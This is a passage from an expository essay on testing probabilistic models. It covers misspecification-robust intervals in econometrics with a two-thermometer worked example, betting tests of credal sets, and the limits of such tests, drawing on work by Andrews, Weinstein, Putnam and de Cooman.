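Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, find the same behaviour in econometrics. A researcher estimates a quantity θ from several equations that would all hold exactly if the model were right. To allow for misspecification, the researcher assumes that the overall size of the errors is at most d. Let J be the smallest squared error that any value of θ could leave. The possible values of θ then form an interval with half-width

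σ · √(d² − J)

where σ depends on the model. As J grows, the data fit the model worse and the interval shrinks. When J reaches d² it is a single point, and beyond that it is empty.

For example, suppose two thermometers are in the same room and the squares of their errors add up to at most 4. Then J is half the squared difference between the readings, and σ is 1/√2.

| Readings | J | Possible temperatures | 50% interval |
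|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 18.6 to 21.4 | 20 |
| 19 and 21 | 2 | 19 to 21 | 19 to 21 |
| 18.6 and 21.4 | 3.9 | 19.8 to 20.2 | 18.6 to 21.4 |
| 18.5 and 21.5 | 4.5 | none | 18.5 to 21.5 |

The third pair of readings disagrees badly but gives a narrow range, because explaining the disagreement takes almost all the error that the researcher allowed. Andrews and colleagues propose an alternative interval, shown in the last column, which widens as J grows and needs no limit on the errors. It assumes that errors of a given size are equally likely in every direction. This assumption matters because the readings reveal only the difference between the two errors. If both thermometers are in the sun, they may be wrong by the same amount. They would then agree perfectly, and the alternative interval would be a single point. Andrews and colleagues note that the data can put a lower bound on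 the size of the misspecification, but never an upper bound.

### After a rejection

A failed test doesn't determine what to believe next. When the gambler's stake reaches 20, the coin agent has reason to drop its set, but not to conclude that the coin is an 80% coin. A 75% coin would also have brought the stake to 20, after about 70 tosses. The agent could fall back on the vacuous set and refuse to trade, or add a new hypothesis as open-minded Bayesians do. Ortoleva's rule selects a replacement, but only from hypotheses the agent had already ranked with ρ.

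The rejection depends on a premise that isn't in the credal set. Under every member of the set, the stake may reach 20 by luck, so reaching 20 doesn't contradict the set. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) treats this kind of test as a betting version of Cournot's principle, that an event of low probability, specified in advance, is not expected to happen. Someone has to choose the threshold for "low". Passing a test is weak evidence for the set unless the test was likely to expose an error in it. Gelman and Shalizi accept that no model is safe from criticism, even if it passes every check.

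### Does the regress return?

The regress returns if the agent decides in advance how it will respond to each rejection. Weinstein proves that an agent that sometimes changes its model makes the same choices as some ordinary Bayesian on every bet that doesn't depend on what happens after the agent next changes its model. That Bayesian's prior includes every model the agent would ever adopt. A test with a fixed list of replacement models is therefore nearly equivalent to a larger model, and the truth may lie outside that model too.

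A test without replacements requires less commitment. The 5% limit on false rejections follows from the credal set alone, and nobody has to claim that the bets would detect every error. The gambler can also change strategy partway through, for example by starting to bet on switches after noticing some, as long as each bet is placed before its toss. Gelman and Shalizi's statistician can likewise think of a new check after seeing the data, whereas an agent that relies on a prior has to include its doubts before the evidence arrives.

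But no program can detect every pattern. Putnam's argument about predictors also applies to a program that chooses the gambler's bets. For every allowed bet, the stake doesn't grow on at least one side of the coin, and if every toss lands on such a side, the gambler never gains. A second gambler who knew the first one's program could predict every toss in that sequence and multiply the stake by 5/3 each time, passing 20 after six tosses.

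De Cooman and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, there is a universal betting strategy whose stake grows without limit whenever the stake of any strategy in a broad algorithmic class does. Like Solomonoff's mixture, this strategy cannot be computed exactly. An agent that runs real tests has to choose which patterns to bet on, and that choice depends on someone's judgement about how the set might fail.
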